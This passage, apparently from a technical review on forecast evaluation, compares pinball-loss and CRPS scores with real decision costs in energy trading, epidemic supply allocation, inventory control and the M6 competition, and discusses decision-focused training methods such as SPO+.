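The CRPS also only partly matches the farm's decision. The farm acts on roughly one quantile of power, while the CRPS in the comparison covers every quantile of wind speed. The simulated turbines run at full power in winds of 13 to 23 metres per second, so forecasting 15 when the actual speed is 20 worsens the CRPS without changing how much power the farm promises. For forecasts one day ahead, when most wind power is sold, the machine-learning model had a slightly worse CRPS but slightly lower costs.

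All these cost functions are invented, because Raeth and Ludwig found none that real users had published for such decisions. The largest percentages come from particular combinations of threshold and cost ratio, and one year contains a limited number of cold spells and heatwaves. The biggest differences in the frost task appeared in forecasts made 10 to 15 days ahead, but a grower can often wait until much closer to the cold night to cover plants.

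A more serious problem is that Raeth and Ludwig checked the two models against different weather records. They compared IFS ENS with the European centre's own analysis, and the machine-learning model with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which that model was also trained. If one record is half a degree colder near a frost threshold, it contains more damaging nights, so costs will differ even if the forecasts are equally good. The study shows that similar scores can accompany different costs, but it does not establish which model a grower should use.

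### Dividing medical supplies among states

Public health agencies often must divide a fixed stock of supplies among many places. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich, Rogers and Ray score epidemic forecasts by how well they would guide this allocation. They compare the results with those from the weighted interval score, the usual score in this field. That score is a weighted sum of pinball losses, and with its standard weights it approximates the CRPS.

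*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, which proposed the weighted interval score, explains that quantiles suit an outbreak because forecasters who instead give probabilities for ranges of cases must first agree on the ranges. This is difficult when case numbers vary widely and time is short. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub therefore collected forecasts as quantiles, with 23 quantiles for each forecast of a state's daily hospital admissions.

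Suppose an agency wants to minimise the expected shortage across all regions. Moving one unit from region A to region B increases the expected shortage in A by the probability that A would have needed it, and reduces the expected shortage in B by the probability that B will need it. At the best allocation these probabilities are equal. Every region therefore gets the same quantile of its own forecast, at the level that uses up the stock.

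For example, an agency has 10 truckloads of oxygen for two regions. It forecasts their needs as exponential distributions with means of 1 and 4 truckloads, so small needs are the most likely. The agency sends 2 truckloads to the first region and 8 to the second, which is the 0.86 quantile of each forecast. If the actual needs are 1 and 10, the second region is 2 truckloads short. Perfect foresight would have reduced the total shortage to 1 truckload, so the allocation score, which counts only avoidable shortage, is 2 − 1 = 1. If the agency had only 5 truckloads, it would send 1 and 4, and the score would be zero because no other allocation could have met more of the need.

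Doubling both predicted means would cut the average pinball loss at the median from 1.88 to 1.21, but the second region would still get four times as much as the first. An agency with a fixed stock needs to know how the regions compare, much as a battery operator needs the right order of prices more than their exact level.

The decision uses one quantile per region, but the quantile level depends on the stock and the forecasts, so no pinball loss at a fixed level matches the decision. The expected total shortage is the sum of the expected regional shortages, so the decision does not require a joint distribution.

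### The Omicron winter

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to two-week-ahead forecasts for the 50 states and Washington, D.C., during the Omicron wave of 2021–22. They assumed a stock of 15,000 units and that each new hospital admission would need one unit. The table shows six of the ten models for 3 January 2022.

| Model | Weighted interval score | Avoidable unmet need |
|---|---|---|
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 91 | 995 |
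| JHUAPL-Bucky | 102 | 1,358 |
| CU-select | 133 | 669 |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 159 | 873 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 170 | 1,175 |
| UVA-Ensemble | 213 | 2,469 |

JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best interval score of the ten models but the third-worst allocation. Its predictions were closer to the actual admissions in many states, but an allocation based on them would have given too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, but they captured the states' relative needs better. In 30 of the 44 pairs of models with different interval scores (68%), the model with the better score also had the better allocation.

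The agreement was closer over 13 weeks. Nine models submitted forecasts for every week, and 30 of their 36 pairs (83%) were in the same order by average interval score as by average allocation score. JHUAPL-SLPHospEns ranked first by interval score but fourth by allocation score. The Hub's main ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, ranked second by interval score and first by allocation score.

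The two averages also weight weeks differently. The interval score was highest just after the peak, when admissions and forecast errors were largest. Avoidable shortages were largest when total need was close to 15,000, both as need rose and as it fell. When the stock was more than enough for everyone, even a poor forecast did little harm. The plain average score does not account for these differences in stakes, just as it does not account for a wind farm's changing penalties.

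Dividing the supplies in proportion to population, without any forecast, left an average avoidable shortage of 464 units. Only the main ensemble did better, with 389. JHUAPL-SLPHospEns left 526 despite having the best interval score. Comparing forecasts with a simple rule like this shows whether they are worth using, which ranking them by pinball loss cannot show.

The exercise did not reproduce a real decision. New admissions only roughly measure the need for equipment such as ventilators, and the score does not account for fairness or transport costs. Gerding and colleagues chose a stock of 15,000 because it would create a shortage at the peak and a surplus before and after it. For 3 January, though, the ranking was fairly stable across stocks from 200 to 60,000.

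Gerding and colleagues also had to reconstruct full distributions from the 23 submitted quantiles, because the required level usually fell between two of them. The reconstruction may have affected some allocations. The teams also did not know that their forecasts would be judged on the resulting allocations. Gerding and colleagues suggest that a future forecasting project could ask teams to submit allocations directly.

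### Stock control in shops

A shop's decision looks closer to the newsvendor problem, except that its stock carries over from day to day. Under an order-up-to policy, the shop checks its stock at regular intervals and orders enough to bring stock on hand and on order up to a target. The target is usually a quantile of demand over the time until the next order can arrive.

Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, simulated this policy with retail sales data from the M5 forecasting competition. They generated quantile forecasts with several popular methods and calculated the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. Accuracy mattered more when the cost of holding stock was similar to or higher than the cost of lost sales. When lost sales were more expensive, the most accurate method was not always the best for the shop.

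This is probably because expensive lost sales move the order quantity away from the middle of the demand distribution. Suppose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the shop makes a single order. Method A predicts the right mean but a standard deviation of only 10, while method B predicts a mean of 110 and the right standard deviation.

| | Order, method A | Order, method B | Expected cost, A | Expected cost, B |
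|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover £1, lost sale £1 | 100 | 110 | £16 | £18 |
| Leftover £1, lost sale £19 | 116 | 143 | £63 | £45 |

Method A has the better median forecast and costs less when a lost sale and a leftover are equally expensive. When a lost sale costs 19 times as much as a leftover, the shop stocks to the 0.95 quantile, and method A's narrow forecast leaves it short too often. The pinball loss at level 0.95 would correctly favour method B, but a measure dominated by the centre of the distribution could favour method A. Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues, also using M5 data, make the related point in *Product sales probabilistic forecasting* that a company setting safety stocks needs methods that estimate the upper part of the sales distribution.

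Using the right quantile level is not enough if the forecasts cover single days and the shop orders for several. Suppose daily demand has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and days are independent. The 0.95 quantiles of four days add up to about 60 units, but the 0.95 quantile of the four-day total is only about 50. If high demand on one day tends to continue on the next, the correct target is higher than 50, even though the daily quantiles and their pinball losses are the same. An order-up-to policy therefore uses one quantile of total demand, which depends on the joint distribution of daily demand.

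Theodorou and colleagues found that the most accurate method was especially likely not to be the best choice for products that sell only occasionally, and when the shop reviewed its stock often and received deliveries quickly. This may be partly because shops stock whole units. If a shop rounds its target up, 0.9 quantile forecasts of 1.1 and 1.9 both lead it to stock two items. If two customers come, the lower forecast has nine times the pinball loss of the higher one, but the shop makes both sales with either forecast. Such ties matter less when the order covers hundreds of units.

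*Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) tests methods on M5 sales and on spare parts using a scaled pinball loss, which divides each product's loss by the typical size of its past changes in demand so that fast-selling products don't dominate the average across products. But a retailer's costs also depend on margins and storage, so improving the forecast for a cheap product can lower the average scaled loss by a larger percentage than it lowers costs.

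Companies can also gain by changing how they use a forecast. Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023), in *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, found with M5 data that better forecasts generally reduced inventory costs, but that optimising the stock policy could reduce them further. The bid limits in the Danish wind study had a similar effect. Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019), in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, note that forecast errors often do not translate linearly into inventory results.

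### Forecasting and investing in M6

The M6 competition asked participants to forecast the relative returns of 100 investments and to choose a portfolio. Half of the investments were shares in large US companies, and half were exchange-traded funds, which hold many assets and trade like shares. Teams could submit new forecasts and portfolios every four weeks for almost a year, starting in March 2022 (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023, *The M6 forecasting competition*).

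For each of the 100 investments, teams gave the probability that its return would be in the lowest fifth, the next fifth, and so on, rather than quantile forecasts. The organisers used the ranked probability score, a version of the CRPS for ordered categories. It adds up the probabilities from the bottom fifth upwards and averages the squared differences between these running totals and those for the actual result. Lower scores are better, and a team that always gave each fifth a probability of 20% would score 0.16.

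They judged portfolios by total return divided by the standard deviation of daily returns, a variant of the Sharpe ratio. Among 138 teams, this ratio had a correlation of 0.04 with the forecasting score. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.21, so the data rule out a strong link across teams but not a weak one.

Makridakis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 among the best 20% of teams and took it as some evidence that good forecasting and good investing went together. It is weak evidence that better forecasts earned more, because they selected these teams by the average of their forecasting and investment ranks. Even if the two ranks were unrelated among all teams, they would have a correlation of about −0.5 among the selected teams, since a team that was weak at one task could qualify only by being strong at the other. This trade-off would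 appear as a positive correlation between the unadjusted scores, because lower forecasting scores are better but higher return ratios are better.

Overconfidence may have hidden some useful information in the forecasts. Suppose the true probabilities for the five fifths are 16%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 24%. A correct forecast has an expected score of 0.158, slightly better than the 0.160 of equal probabilities. A forecaster who triples every difference from 20% gives 8%, 14%, 20%, 26% and 32%, and has an expected score of 0.166. Both forecasts imply that the investment is better than average, but the second scores worse than a forecast with no information. Only 38 of the 163 teams that took part from the start beat equal probabilities, and even those 38 were overconfident when they gave high probabilities.

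### Turning the M6 forecasts into portfolios

A portfolio's risk, like the risk of a battery's trades, depends on how prices move together, so choosing a portfolio requires a forecast of their joint distribution. The M6 forecasts covered each investment separately and gave only its return relative to the others.

Makridakis and colleagues tested how much this mattered by building new portfolios from the submitted forecasts and their own risk model. They grouped the submissions by the rank correlation between the forecasts and the returns that followed. The table gives the median annualized return-to-risk ratio for each group.

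| Typical rank correlation | Submitted portfolios | Rebuilt portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | −1.4 | −3.2 |
| −0.08 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.08 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.22 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The rebuilt portfolios did better in months when the forecasts had ranked the investments roughly correctly and worse when they had not. This shows that better use of the forecasts would have strengthened the link with returns. However, a portfolio that buys the investments with the highest forecasts will naturally do well in the months when those forecasts prove right, and an investor can identify those months only in hindsight.

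The grouping also does not use the ranked probability score. Before building the portfolios, the researchers rescaled each submission's forecasts to a common spread. If the forecaster in the earlier example exaggerated equally for every investment, the correct and exaggerated forecasts would therefore lead to the same portfolio, even though their ranked probability scores would differ.

For the ten best forecasters, rebuilding the portfolios raised the average ratio from 0.23 to 0.87. For the ten best investors, it reduced the ratio from 2.05 to 0.65, which suggests that their success did not come from the forecasts they submitted. The organisers also worked backwards from each portfolio to the forecasts that would have justified it. On average, these had a correlation of only 0.32 with the forecasts the team submitted. Forecasting and investing had separate prizes, so a team could concentrate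 on just one.

Luck made a link even harder to detect. Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether all the teams could have had the same expected return-to-risk ratio and found no evidence against it (p = 0.926). Simulated teams that chose their positions at random produced results as extreme as the real ones. In another simulation, a team with an expected ratio almost twice the market's finished in the top ten only 15% of the time.

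This limits how well any forecasting score could have predicted the teams' results. If lasting skill explained 4% of the variation in those results and luck explained the rest, even a perfect measure of skill would have a correlation of only 0.2 with them. The teams may still have differed in skill, because one year is a short test for so many of them.

The prizes also rewarded rank rather than return. Most teams mainly bet that prices would rise, so a team could stand out by betting that many would fall. Staněk simulated a strategy designed to win this way. Despite a negative expected return, it came first 1.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for an ordinary random portfolio. In the real competition, teams that bet less on rising prices than the median team did took 24 of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year. A team using such a strategy would have had good reason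 to choose a portfolio that did not match its forecasts.

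## Experiments that train forecasts on the decision's cost

Forecasters usually train a model to minimize a general measure of error on past data, such as the pinball loss or the squared error. Decision-focused training instead minimizes the money lost in the decision that follows. Comparing the two methods gives another test of the pinball loss, because if a low pinball loss were enough to make the best decision, training on the decision's cost would not raise profit. Some early energy experiments reported large gains from cost-based training, but in two recent ones the differences were below 1%, with each method ahead in one.

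The test is uninformative for the newsvendor problem, where the cost is already the pinball loss at the critical level. It would also show no difference for a model that produced the true distribution, because that distribution leads to the best decision whatever loss the model was trained on. Differences appear when a model cannot avoid some errors and the training loss determines where it makes them.

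### Why the gradient vanishes

Each round of decision-focused training has four steps:

1. The model makes a forecast, for example of tomorrow's prices.
2. An optimiser finds the best action for that forecast.
3. The program calculates the regret of that action at the actual prices.
4. It works out how a small change in each parameter would change the regret (the gradient) and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it.

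The fourth step usually fails. Suppose a battery operator must buy 1 MWh at either 3:00 or 5:00. The actual prices are €30 and €40, but the forecasts are €45 and €42, so the operator buys at 5:00 and has a regret of €10. Lowering the 3:00 forecast from €45 to €43 would make it more accurate, but the operator would still buy at 5:00 with the same regret. The gradient is therefore zero, and training does not adjust the model. When the 3:00 forecast drops below €42, the regret jumps to zero, and the gradient is undefined at that point.

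Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, replace the regret with a substitute called the SPO+ loss, which is never smaller than the regret and has a useful slope. In the example it equals

max(0, actual gap − 2 × predicted gap),

where the gap is the 5:00 price minus the 3:00 price. The actual gap is €10 and the predicted gap is −€3, so the loss is 16. Each €1 added to the predicted gap lowers the loss by 2, until it reaches zero at a predicted gap of €5.

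The derivation of the loss for larger problems has three steps. It starts from the regret, which is the actual cost of the chosen action minus the lowest possible cost. Subtracting and adding back α times the action's predicted cost leaves the regret unchanged.

- The first step takes the maximum over all allowed actions, instead of only the one that looks best under the forecast. With the best choice of α, this does not change the value.
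- The second step fixes α at 2. In the example, the result is −44 + 2 × 42 − 30 = 10, still equal to the regret.
- The third step replaces the lowest predicted cost, €42, with the predicted cost of the action that was actually best, €45. This raises the result to 16.

The final loss is convex in the forecast, so a linear model trained on it cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. To find the gradient, the program solves the decision problem again with prices equal to twice the forecast minus the actual price, here €60 at 3:00 and €44 at 5:00. The operator would buy at 5:00 at those prices, but the best decision at the actual prices was to buy at 3:00. The gradient comes from the difference between these two decisions, so training lowers the model's 3:00 forecast and raises its 5:00 forecast.

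*Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) gives conditions under which a nearly minimal SPO+ loss guarantees a nearly minimal regret. The method is still in use, for example in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026). Another approach adds random noise to the forecast and averages the resulting decisions, so that a small improvement in the forecast changes the average decision. With noise of standard deviation €5 on each price, the operator in the example would buy at 3:00 in 34% of draws, and in 39% if the predicted gap rose by €1. *Perturbed Decision-Focused Learning for Modeling Strategic Energy Storage* (2024) applies this approach to batteries.

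### The form of the model

Cost-based training helps most when the model is too simple for the data. In one of Elmachtoub and Grigas's examples, a driver chooses between two roads whose costs are curved functions of a single input, but the model can only fit straight lines. Least squares, which minimises squared error, produces lines that follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver often takes the wrong road. Training on regret produces lines that fit the data very poorly, but the driver makes no wrong choices on the training data because the lines cross in the right place.

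Elmachtoub and Grigas also simulated routes across a grid with 40 road segments and used linear models to predict the cost of each segment. When the true relationship was close to linear, all the linear methods did about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead on noisy data. When it was strongly curved, SPO+ generally did best, and only a random forest trained on 5,000 examples matched it. One of the other losses was absolute error, which is twice the pinball loss at the median. This is direct evidence, though only from artificial data, that training on a decision's cost can beat training on a pinball loss.

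The order reverses when the model has the right form. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove that with enough data, fitting the model by maximum likelihood and then optimising gives lower regret than choosing parameters by the decision's cost. The result holds for the whole distribution of regret as well as its average.

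Even for the newsvendor, the better forecasting method depends on whether the assumed demand distribution is correct. Suppose demand is normally distributed and a shop needs its 0.9 quantile. The shop can calculate the quantile from the estimated mean and standard deviation, or it can pick the order that would have had the lowest pinball loss on past days. In a large sample, the second method's average excess cost is about 60% higher because it uses less of the information in the data. But if demand follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the shop needs the 0.99 quantile, fitting a normal distribution gives 3.33 instead of 4.61, however much data the shop has. Minimising the pinball loss would give the correct value with enough data.

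### Early battery experiments

In *Electricity Price Prediction for Energy Storage System Arbitrage*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied decision-focused training to six years of hourly prices from PJM, an American electricity market. They trained a neural network to minimize a substitute for the regret plus a multiple of the squared error. The table shows how the multiple affected the root-mean-square error (RMSE) and the battery's profit.

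| Training loss | RMSE | Average daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 0.320 | $20.34 |
| Substitute regret only | 0.578 | $29.91 |
| Substitute regret + 25 × squared error | 0.294 | $29.86 |
| Substitute regret + 50 × squared error | 0.199 | $29.46 |
| Substitute regret + 100 × squared error | 0.153 | $28.87 |
| Substitute regret + 200 × squared error | 0.144 | $27.22 |

The paper emphasises the 47% gain in profit from the first row to the third. This probably overstates the benefit, because the network trained only on squared error had evidently not finished learning. Its squared error was larger than that of the four networks in the bottom rows. Those four rows are more convincing. As the weight on squared error rose, the RMSE halved but profit fell by 9%. The network trained only on squared error made large errors in a few afternoon hours, which led to bad trades, while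 decision-focused training spread the errors more evenly over the day.

A random forest and another neural network had about a tenth of the decision-focused network's RMSE but earned less, at $28.94 and $28.14 a day. The size of this difference is uncertain because profit and regret should add up to the same perfect-foresight profit for every model, and the figures for these two do not. The decision-focused network's lead over the random forest is $0.92 a day measured by profit but $0.48 measured by regret. Sang and colleagues also drew their test days at random from the same six years as the training days, so the models had trained on days before and after the test days, while a real trader has only past data.

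### Five losses for the same price model

In *Loss functions in regression models*, Serafin and Weron (2024) fitted the same regressions to German day-ahead prices using squared, absolute, percentage and pinball losses, and a new directional loss. They then simulated a battery trading from 2021 to 2024. It traded only if the predicted price difference between its selling and buying hours, after energy losses, exceeded a threshold. In the main test, each cycle of charging and discharging cost €100.

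The directional loss is the absolute error plus a penalty for predicting the wrong sign. The penalty is three times the absolute value of the product of the predicted and actual spreads. If the actual spread is 2, forecasts of 5 and −1 both have an absolute error of 3, but the first has a loss of 3 and the second has a loss of 3 + 3 × 2 × 1 = 9.

No loss function was best every year. At a cost of €100 per cycle, the directional loss and the pinball loss at low quantile levels gave the highest total profits in 2023 and 2024. Squared error did best in 2022, when prices were extremely volatile. At €50 per cycle, the directional loss still did best in 2023 and 2024, but the pinball loss at low quantile levels did poorly. When cycles cost nothing, the models that traded most often earned the most.

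A short calculation suggests why the directional loss and the low-level pinball loss gave similar results at the higher cost. For a positive forecast, the expected directional loss is lowest at the quantile with level

0.5 − 1.5 × (average size of negative spreads, counting positive ones as zero).

If the spread is −1 on a tenth of days and positive otherwise, the quantile level is 0.35. The directional loss therefore also produces a forecast below the median, so the battery trades less often. This helps when cycles are expensive, but a trader could get much the same effect by keeping the median forecast and raising the threshold.

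Serafin and Weron prefer to judge forecasts by profit per trade and the Sharpe ratio, but profit per trade can favour a worse forecast. With a threshold of €50 and a cost of €100, a trader with perfect foresight accepts a spread of €55 and loses €45. A trader who forecasts €49 stays out and avoids the loss. In 2021, some models earned more per trade than a trader with perfect foresight would have. The study does not report the forecasts' accuracy, so it cannot show whether the more profitable loss functions also gave lower pinball losses.

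### Results from 2025 and 2026

The HEFTCom2024 data allow a cleaner comparison. After the competition, Pu and colleagues of team GEB trained a small neural network directly to minimize the revenue lost through bad bids, using their output forecast and the time of day as inputs. They also trained a second model on the same inputs to predict the price spread by minimizing squared error, then calculated bids from its predictions.

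| Method | Revenue, February–July 2023 | Revenue, competition period |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the median forecast | £305.94m | £87.62m |
| Predict the spread by squared error, then calculate the bid | £306.37m | £87.76m |
| Use the average spread for the time of day | £307.26m | £88.00m |
| Train on lost revenue | £307.75m | £88.12m |

With the same inputs, training on lost revenue earned 0.45% more in the first period and 0.41% more in the second. Compared with the team's simple average of past spreads, it earned 0.16% and 0.14% more. The competition's winner, SVK, also trained a model to predict the best bids.

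The gain is possible because the forecasts affect revenue only through the bid. An output forecast that is too high raises the bid, while overestimating the imbalance price relative to the day-ahead price lowers it, so the two errors can cancel out. Training on revenue allows such offsetting errors, whereas training for accuracy penalizes them. In some half-hours, the network trained on revenue had larger forecast errors than the team's earlier method but earned more.

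In November 2026, Mukherjee and Panda reported the opposite result for batteries in the Indian day-ahead market. They compared five versions of decision-focused training with conventional statistical forecasts on 1,158 days. The equal-weight average of three statistical forecasts did best, with annual regret 47,000 rupees per megawatt lower (interval 34,000 to 59,000) than the best decision-focused version. The difference is about 0.7% of the profit possible with perfect foresight. On 53 later days, when most prices were at the legal maximum, no decision-focused version beat that average or a regression.

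Their explanation is that a battery's decisions depend only weakly on the overall level of prices, so decision-focused training corrects errors in that level slowly. In the example with two hours, the SPO+ loss depends only on the gap between the two hours' prices, so adding €1,000 to both forecasts would not change it. Even with energy losses, the level matters only slightly. The forecast level was wrong by about 2,450 rupees per MWh with 150 training steps, roughly a quarter of the current price cap, and by about 430 with 5,000 steps.

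Such errors can do harm because the operator first lowered every forecast above the cap to the cap, which can erase the price differences that make a trade worthwhile. They would do little harm if the operator used the forecasts directly. In exploratory tests, Mukherjee and Panda got better results by taking the price level from a separate model and using the decision-focused model only for how prices vary over the day.

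Their main comparison also tests an average of three forecasts against individual decision-focused models, so part of the average's advantage may come from averaging. They limit their conclusion to the versions they tested and cite another 2026 study that found strong results for decision-focused training in energy storage. *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage* (2025) builds more of the market into training, including the battery's bids and how the market clears them. This might avoid some mismatches between training and use, but it also ties the forecast more closely to one set of market rules.

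### Weighting the score

A company can also keep a general score but give more weight to the levels or outcomes that matter to it. To weight levels, it can multiply the pinball loss at each level by a fixed positive number, as in the scores that match a business's payoffs. A grid operator worried about shortages could weight the losses at levels 0.95 and 0.99 ten times as heavily as the others.

The forecaster can instead weight outcomes with the threshold-weighted CRPS, which Taggart describes. The CRPS takes a squared difference at each possible value, and the threshold-weighted version multiplies it by a weight, such as 1 above 150 MWh and 0 below. The weight can also rise gradually. Gneiting and Ranjan showed in 2011 that this score is still proper.

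The weight must not depend on whether an extreme outcome occurred. Suppose the wind farm's output is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200 MWh, and its operator cares most about output above 150 MWh. The correct median forecast is 100 MWh. The table compares it with an exaggerated median of 175 MWh under two scoring methods. The first scores only the hours with output above 150 MWh. The second is the weighted pinball loss, which counts every hour but raises every forecast and outcome below 150 MWh to 150 MWh before scoring.

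| Median forecast | Average loss, only hours above 150 MWh | Average weighted loss, all hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MWh (correct) | 37.5 | 3.1 |
| 175 MWh (exaggerated) | 6.3 | 10.9 |

Scoring only the windy hours makes the exaggerated forecast look much better than the correct one, because it leaves out the hours when exaggerating would be wrong. A model trained on only those hours would learn to exaggerate too. The weighted loss counts the false alarms, so the correct forecast scores better.

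Other ways of selecting cases have similar problems. Taggart describes a weather agency that compares two systems only when at least one predicts 20 mm of rain or more. A forecaster can bring an hour into the comparison by raising a forecast to 20 mm. If the agency selects hours by one system's forecasts alone, that system's forecaster can avoid the comparison by never predicting more than 19.9 mm. Selecting by season or time of day is safe, because forecasters can't influence either and know both in advance.

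Weighted scores suit decisions that depend on particular levels or thresholds, but they cannot add information that hourly quantiles leave out. Even if a score gives more weight to very high and very low prices, a battery operator cannot learn from hourly quantiles which hour will be cheapest or how prices in different hours move together. Hirsch and Ziel call the weighting of scoring rules an active area of research and propose a proper score based on Kendall's tau for the order of prices.

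### One decision or many

The case for decision-focused training is strongest for a company that makes the same decision every day, knows its costs and uses a simple model. Such a model has limited flexibility, and training it on a general score uses some of that flexibility to reduce errors that cost the company nothing. Even a small improvement can be worthwhile, as in GEB's test, where 0.41% was worth about £360,000 over three months, probably far more than the cost of training a small network.

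A general forecast suits an organisation with many users or changing assets better. A public weather service cannot train on the costs of every farmer and grid operator. A battery company that buys a battery with a different duration, or faces a new fee, can use its existing price forecast in a new optimisation. If it had trained the forecast on regret, it would have to retrain it, because the best forecast for one battery may be poor for another. Staff may also find a decision-focused forecast hard to check, because its prices can be far from realistic even when the resulting trades are good.

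Hirsch and Ziel add that researchers often design custom losses ad hoc, whereas strong theory supports learning with scoring rules. The directional loss is an example of ad hoc design, since Serafin and Weron chose its factor of 3 arbitrarily. The criticism applies less to SPO+, which has a derivation and guarantees. Those guarantees cover the regret of the forecast as trained, but not later changes to the forecast, such as lowering it to a price cap.

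How wrong the model is explains much of the disagreement. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that either approach can do better, but a company rarely knows in advance whether its model has the right form. It can train both versions and compare their regret on a later period, using the same inputs and optimiser and including any adjustments it makes before trading. If the difference is half a per cent, it may take years to tell which version is better.

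GEB's design avoids some of this conflict. The network trained on lost revenue took an ordinary output forecast as one of its inputs. If the trading rules changed, the team could retrain only that small network, leaving the wind and solar models and their quantile forecasts unchanged.
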